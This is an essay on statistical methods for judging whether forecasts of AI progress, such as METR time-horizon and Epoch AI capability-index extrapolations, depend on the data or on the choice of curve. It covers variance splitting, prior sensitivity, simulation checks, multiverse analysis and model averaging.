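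AI time horizons are shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies than on METR's suite, but estimates of the gap differ. Redwood Research estimated that they were two or three times shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap at 80% success. Extrapolations of METR's measure were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times Google's. The different success rates may explain part of the disagreement. The gap matters for forecasts of when AI could replace a company's programmers, because that date depends on the company's internal work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would add 18 months even if internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, and Naam reports that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October.

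The largest recent revision had little to do with the curve for time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Together, these imply that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The model seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up research, an effect the group had sharply reduced when it rebuilt the model in 2025.

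But that outcome is an estimate. METR's range for the overall ratio is 1.3 to 3, so an 80% share would make AI's contribution a factor of 1.2 to 2.6. At the low end, it would be much less clear that the model had failed.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a developer's human researchers, to arrive in 2027. Their methods give median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extrapolate the same recent acceleration, so they could all be wrong if it proves temporary. The forecast also assumes that developers will not deliberately slow down. The group urges them to do so, and if they do, the forecast will not be tested in 2027.

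## Tests that show whether the data or the model produced a conclusion

An analyst can check now whether a forecast for 2032 depends on the data or on the choice of curve by refitting the same data under other assumptions and seeing how much the forecast changes. Before starting, the analyst should write down the quantity to estimate, the models to fit and the reason for including each one. Otherwise, the analyst could be tempted to drop an inconvenient curve after seeing its forecast.

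### Splitting the uncertainty

The simplest check splits the uncertainty about an answer into disagreement between models and uncertainty within each model. Suppose model *m* gives an average answer μₘ with variance *V*ₘ, and the analyst gives it a weight *w*ₘ, with all the weights adding up to 1. If μ̄ is the weighted average of the answers, then

total variance = Σ *w*ₘ*V*ₘ + Σ *w*ₘ(μₘ − μ̄)²

The first sum is the variance within models and the second is the variance between them. Dividing the second by the total gives the between-model share.

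Moss's crossing dates in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* are enough for this calculation. A 95% interval spans about four standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about a quarter of its width.

| Curve | One month: mean date | Standard deviation | 125 years: mean date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | 3.5 months | Jul 2032 | 7 months |
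| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | 4.75 months | Dec 2029 | 11 months |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | 5 months | Jun 2030 | 12.25 months |

For the one-month horizon, the models' mean dates fall 10, 0 and 2 months after November 2027, and their equally weighted average is 4 months. The squared distances from that average are 36, 16 and 4, so the variance between models is 18.7. The variances within the models average 19.9. Differences between models therefore account for 18.7/38.6, or 48%, of the total variance. For the 125-year horizon, the variance is 180 between models and 107 within them, so the share is 63%. Using the more exact figure of 3.92 standard deviations per interval lowers the shares to 47% and 62%.

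A conclusion depends mainly on the model if this share is above one half and the data cannot rank the models. Moss's scores could not rank the curves, so the 125-year date meets both conditions, while the share for the one-month date is just under one half. Johnson divided the variance in a similar way for animal populations. After differences between populations are removed, the choice of model accounts for a third of the remaining variance in the long-run rate of return, but only about 3% for density dependence.

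The share can mislead because it depends on which models are listed. The quadratic and the power law both bend upwards here, so equal weights put two-thirds of the total on acceleration. Giving half the weight to the straight line and a quarter to each of the others raises the shares to 54% and 68%. Leaving out the straight line lowers them to 4% and 6%. Moss describes a reader who believes in superexponential growth and weights the two accelerating curves equally. This reader would find that the choice of curve hardly matters, because the list leaves out the straight line.

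Moss's intervals are too narrow, which also inflates the shares. If the correct intervals were 1.5 times as wide, the shares would fall to 29% and 43%, so neither date would depend mainly on the model.

Adding Moss's saturating curve makes the calculation impossible. AI systems almost never reach either level under that curve, so it has no finite average date, and neither does any mixture that includes it. The analyst can instead calculate the probability of reaching a level by a fixed date. The chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2028 is roughly 84% under the straight line, 98% under each accelerating curve and zero under the saturating one. The average is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The variance between the four probabilities is 0.17, so the between-model share is about 80%.

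### Comparing the answer with what was assumed

Bayesian analysts can also check how far the data moved an estimate from its prior. When Moss fitted a curve in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, the posterior distribution of that date was nearly the same as the prior, so any date taken from that fit would mainly reflect Moss's assumption rather than the data.

Moss did not test how sensitive the other results were to their priors, expecting little effect with so much data. This is reasonable for the ability of a single AI system, which has attempted hundreds of tasks. But the evidence about the shape of the trend depends on how many systems there are and how many years they cover, and more attempts by the same systems add little. Moss also thought the priors would largely determine 80% horizons if the model estimated human times instead of taking them as known, because the public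 data include only one time per task.

Posterior contraction summarises this comparison, but its value depends on how wide the prior was. In the earlier example of 15 AI systems over three years, the data alone determine the curvature *c* with a standard error of 0.17. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Standard deviation of the posterior | Contraction | Weight of the prior in the estimate |
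|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 3% |

Every row uses the same data, so a contraction of 0.97 mostly reflects how little the analyst assumed. A standard deviation of 0.17 still shifts a three-year forecast by a factor of about ten. High contraction therefore shows that the data outweighed the prior, but there may still be too little data. Low contraction is more useful, as a warning that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

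The analyst should run the comparison on the forecast as well as on the parameters. Johnson's flat prior on the coefficients implied a strong assumption about population regulation, and a harmless-looking prior on curvature can imply a strong assumption about a forecast date. The analyst can reveal such assumptions by drawing parameters from the prior and calculating the date from each draw, before using any data. Without priors, the analyst can fix a parameter at several values, refit the others and see how much worse the fit becomes.

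### Simulating from each model

The process that generated the real data is unknown, so analysts can use simulated data to check whether a method of choosing curves finds the right one. They fit every candidate model to the real data, generate many artificial series from each fitted model, and run the whole analysis on each series. They then tabulate how often the method recovers the process that generated the series, and how far off its estimates are when it doesn't.

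Choosing the best model for a single population is unreliable, but Johnson used this procedure to test whether the errors cancel out over a thousand populations. Johnson constructed ten plausible versions of the whole database, each with known dynamics, and simulated each version 30 times. For every artificial series, Johnson then used AICc, the version of AIC for small samples, to choose among six models with one to three lags, with or without a moving-average term.

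The errors did not cancel. The true share of strongly regulated populations ranged from 3% to 28% across the ten versions, while the average estimates ranged only from 19% to 33%. The method gave 19% when the true share was 3%, and 29% when it was 28%. Repeated simulations of the same version differed by only about one percentage point, so an ecologist would have seen a precise estimate that could be far from the true share.

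The ecologist could not have corrected the overestimate either, because the size of the correction depends on the true process, which the ecologist is trying to find. The overestimate ranged from 1 to 16 percentage points in Johnson's table (the main text says 2 to 20). Two versions had the same true share, 13.6%, but the method overestimated it by 11 points in one and 7.5 in the other. For strong density dependence, the overestimate was between 6 and 9 points in all ten versions, so subtracting about 8 would have worked quite well. But that test was easier because the true share barely varied.

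Neither Moss nor Epoch AI describes a test of this kind for AI trends. For the 15-system example, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the analyst compares a straight line with a quadratic that can only bend upwards, and assumes independent noise of half a doubling. The table shows how often the analyst would select the quadratic under each criterion.

| Process that generated the data | AIC chooses the bend | BIC chooses the bend |
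|---|---|---|
| Straight line, independent noise | 8% | 5% |
| Random walk with steady drift | 27% | 24% |
| Doubling time shrinks from 7 to 4.3 months, independent noise | 36% | 28% |

Both criteria would miss a major acceleration about two times out of three. They also choose the quadratic almost as often when growth is a random walk with no acceleration as when the acceleration is real. If AIC picks the quadratic, that is fairly good evidence against a straight line with independent noise, but it does little to distinguish real acceleration from a random walk.

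The main weakness of this test is that the analyst can simulate only from processes on the list. Without the middle row, the method would have looked much safer. A wrong curve also sometimes gives a good forecast, so the analyst should record the error in the final answer as well as the chosen model.

### Scoring forecasts at several distances

An analyst who uses expanding-window cross-validation should report errors separately for different forecast distances. Epoch AI scored each curve on the next data point and on all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Its main score uses the six-month window, which includes the nearer points, so it measures forecasts about three months ahead on average if releases are spread evenly.

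The number of separate trials is much smaller than the number of windows. Epoch AI's first window for the ECI ended in June 2024, and the study appeared 22 months later. That is enough time for three non-overlapping six-month periods, or one twelve-month period. Moving the window forward by one AI system at a time produces many more scores, but successive scores cover mostly the same releases, so one favourable year could make a curve do well on all of them.

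Even a long record of good six-month forecasts would not justify a ten-year one, because six-month errors contain almost no information about the parameter that determines the ten-year forecast. Suppose growth has a slight upward bend, with *c* equal to 0.05, and an analyst fits a straight line to three years of data. Six months after the data end, the true value is only 0.16 doublings above the line. With noise of half a doubling, the typical error rises from 0.50 to 0.52, a 5% difference that is too small to detect in three trials. Ten years after the data end, the gap is 6.6 doublings, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 95.

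A sensible rule is to claim tested accuracy only for forecast horizons that fit several times into the historical record. Farmer and Lafond could test forecasts 20 years ahead because they had decades of data on 53 technologies. The record of AI capability is long enough to test forecasts only months ahead, or a year or two at best. Longer forecasts may still be worth making, but they have to be supported by an argument about how AI systems improve.

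Hindsight can also affect these tests through the data. Epoch AI recalculates the whole ECI as results come in, so the score of a system from 2024 partly reflects results from 2026. Kwa and colleagues estimated each system's time horizon separately, partly to avoid this dependence. A stricter test of the ECI would use the scores as they stood on each past date, if Epoch AI has kept them.

### Changing several choices together

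Dropping one data point at a time is the quickest way to find a fragile result. In the 15-system example, raising the last system's horizon by one doubling raises the estimate of *c* by 0.16, nearly as much as a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 4.3 would. METR's interval for a single strong system can be more than three doublings wide. Raising the horizon of a system in the middle of the series lowers the estimate, but by less.

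Dropping one system at a time does not reveal errors that several systems share. Because METR tests successive systems on many of the same tasks, the analyst should also drop whole task families, and all the systems from one developer.

An analyst also makes choices before fitting any curve, and those choices can interact. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, which reruns a study's analysis under every reasonable combination of choices about the data. In 2020, Simonsohn and colleagues described specification-curve analysis, which sorts the resulting estimates from smallest to largest and marks the choices behind each.

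METR's update gives six doubling times, one for each combination of two task suites and three starting dates, which form a very small multiverse analysis. Converted to growth rates, they range from 1.9 to 4.1 doublings per year. The starting date accounts for 89% of the variation among these rates, the task suite for 7% and the interaction between the two for 4%, so an argument about recent growth should focus on the starting date. The suite's share is probably understated, because METR kept the old scores for systems released before 2023.

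Kwa and colleagues came closest to a full multiverse analysis of AI time horizons. They randomly varied the tasks, the attempts, the AI systems, the human times, the weighting and the strength of regularisation, 10,000 times for each, and recalculated when AI systems would reach a one-month horizon. Every recalculation used an exponential trend, and the 80% interval for the date was about two years wide. The researchers warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible future changes in the trend and from doubts about how well the tasks represent real work, and their chart leaves both out.

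Their appendix also gives a quick way to see which choices matter most. o1's horizon was 39 minutes, and reaching one month of work would take eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at the doubling time they used. Halving o1's horizon would delay reaching one month by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. For this reason, ErnestScribbler could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 with little effect on the trend. This holds only for errors that affect all systems alike, because a choice that moves only the newest horizons changes the slope. METR (2026) cautions that results are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as AI systems solve most of the tasks.

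Some results appear only when two modeling choices are combined. For example, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, measured its errors in minutes, and found a plateau at a few hours. Varying one choice at a time would not have shown how much the plateau depended on the combination.

Models that convert test results to horizons can be compared under many scoring rules at once. Statisticians call a score for probabilities *proper* if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. For successes and failures, every proper score is a weighted mixture of simple scores, one for each threshold *q* between 0 and 1. The simple score is a penalty of *q* when the forecast is above *q* and the attempt fails, and 1 − *q* when the forecast is below *q* and the attempt succeeds. If one model has the lower penalty at every threshold, it scores better under every proper score. Nguyen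 and Fithian plotted these penalties and found that their models did better than the shared-slope logistic at almost every threshold above 0.4. Below 0.4, the ranking can still depend on the score.

The share of analyses in a multiverse that reach a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true, since the analyst can raise that share by adding ten slight variations of a favourable choice. Some combinations of choices also make no sense, such as looking for a 2024 break in data that start in 2024. Reporting which choices change the answer is more informative than counting how many analyses agree.

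### Averaging the models

Someone who needs a single forecast can average the models' forecasts, giving more weight to models that predict held-out data better. One common rule, which Johnson used, makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the model's ELPD. This rule can greatly overstate how much better one model is than another. Moss's four curves differed by up to about six points of ELPD, which was too little to rank them, but *e*⁶ is about 400, so the best curve would receive about 400 times the weight of the worst. When Moss added the older AI systems, the largest gap fell to about three points, which would reduce the ratio to about 20. Johnson notes that such weights probably also understate the uncertainty about the model because ELPD penalises complex models only lightly.

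Stacking chooses the weights in a different way. In the method that Johnson takes from a 2018 paper by Yao and colleagues, the analyst looks for the mixture that best predicts the held-out data:

choose *w* to maximise Σᵢ log Σₘ *w*ₘ*p*ₘ(*y*ᵢ)

Here *p*ₘ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that model *m*, fitted without observation *i*, assigns to that observation. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Stacking handles near-copies of a model better than equal weighting does. If two models make identical predictions, adding the second does not improve the mixture, so the pair gets no more weight than one of them would alone.

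But when all the models predict the held-out data equally well, every choice of weights gives the same score. Small random variations in the data then determine the weights, and therefore the long-range forecast. Johnson repeated the ecological analysis with stacking, and population regulation remained much more uncertain than density dependence.

An average can also hide disagreement between the forecasts it combines. The equally weighted average of Moss's three finite dates for the 125-year horizon is December 2030. That is a year after the quadratic's mean date and six months before the straight line's 95% interval begins, so anyone who believes in exponential growth should reject it. Averaging also cannot add a possibility that all the curves omit, so a mixture of these three gives no probability to a permanent ceiling, whatever the weights.

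Averaging the models' forecasts is useful for predictions a few months ahead, where the models nearly agree and their errors may partly cancel. For distant dates, the analyst should report the average, each model's forecast, and the share of the uncertainty that comes from differences between models.

### Keeping absurd models out

Data alone cannot limit the list of models, because an analyst can always invent a curve that fits the data but contradicts a given conclusion. For example, a trend that follows METR's exponential until today and then drops to one second fits every past observation as well as the exponential does, so no statistical test on those observations could exclude it. A critic could therefore object that these tests make any conclusion look fragile.

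Knowledge from outside the series rules out the sudden drop. Developers keep their old AI systems and their methods, so there is no reason to expect the best available system to become thousands of times worse overnight. A defensible model therefore needs an outside argument for its shape as well as a good fit. Such arguments can also justify models that are less comfortable to accept. Kwa and colleagues gave reasons for both faster and slower growth. They expected AI systems to automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, but thought that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, and that recent gains from training systems to act in many steps could be a one-time boost. An analyst who accepts these arguments has to include both curves that steepen and curves that flatten.

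Outside evidence can exclude a model in several ways. A direct observation may contradict it, as when the field voles' cycles of three to four years ruled out a one-lag model. Its forecast may require resources that will not exist, such as a training run that uses more chips than anyone has made. An experiment may show that the model's premise is false, as happened with Kaplan's advice on how large to make AI systems.

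More often, such evidence only changes how plausible a model is. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a ceiling just above present capabilities, but little evidence against a distant one. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. An analyst could reasonably give a nearby ceiling less weight, but should not rule it out.

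The analyst should publish the excluded models and the reasons for excluding them. A reader who finds a reason weak can then put the model back and see what changes. Reporting each model's results separately also limits the effect of including an absurd curve, because it changes only its own row in the table.

### A full test on the public data

The data for such a test are already public. METR's repository has the results for both older task suites, and the ECI scores are in Epoch AI's benchmark archive. The table gives a possible specification of the test.

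| | METR time horizons | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate | Average doubling time since 2023 | Average points per year since 2023 |
| Near forecast | Horizon six months after the last system | Score six months after the last system |
| Distant forecast | Chance of a 2,000-hour horizon by the end of 2028 | Chance of a score of 200 by the end of 2028 |
| Measurement | Separate logistic curves; one shared slope; shared spline; item response model with varying difficulty | Published index; index refitted without each benchmark in turn |
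| Starting dates | 2019, 2023, 2024 | 2022, 2023, 2024 |
| Systems counted | Epoch AI's four rules | The same four rules |
| Trends | Straight line, quadratic, power law, one break, jump with a new slope, S-curve | The same six |
| Noise | Independent; random walk plus measurement error | The same two |
| Errors | In log horizon, with and without weights for precision | In ECI points, with and without weights for precision |

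With two task suites, the METR column allows about 2,300 combinations, minus a few that make no sense. An analyst can fit them all quickly with least squares or maximum likelihood. Bayesian fits take much longer, so the analyst could run them under only one data rule and use them to compare priors with posteriors.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours on these suites as unreliable, so the analyst should enter them in the fits only as "at least 16 hours". A statistician who works with METR explained in reply to Moss that METR's data files record whether each task's human time was measured or estimated. The analyst can therefore repeat the test with measured times only, although few of the longest tasks would remain.

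Simulating 1,000 series from each of the 12 pairs of trend and noise would be enough to show which processes the analysis can tell apart. Forecast scores should cover horizons of 3, 6 and 12 months, plus 24 months for METR's longer series. The analyst should leave Kinniment and colleagues' newer suite out of the fits, align the two suites using AI systems tested on both, and then use the newer one as a final check on the forecasts.

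The analyst should also set the criteria for each verdict in advance. A conclusion could count as coming mainly from the data if the between-model share is below 20%, no single deletion reverses the conclusion, and the stated interval contains the true value in at least 90% of simulations. It would count as coming mainly from the model if the share is above 50% and the simulations show that the data cannot identify the right curve. Anything else would be undecided. These thresholds are conventions, and another analyst might use 10% or 30% instead of 20%, but choosing them before fitting the models prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit the result.
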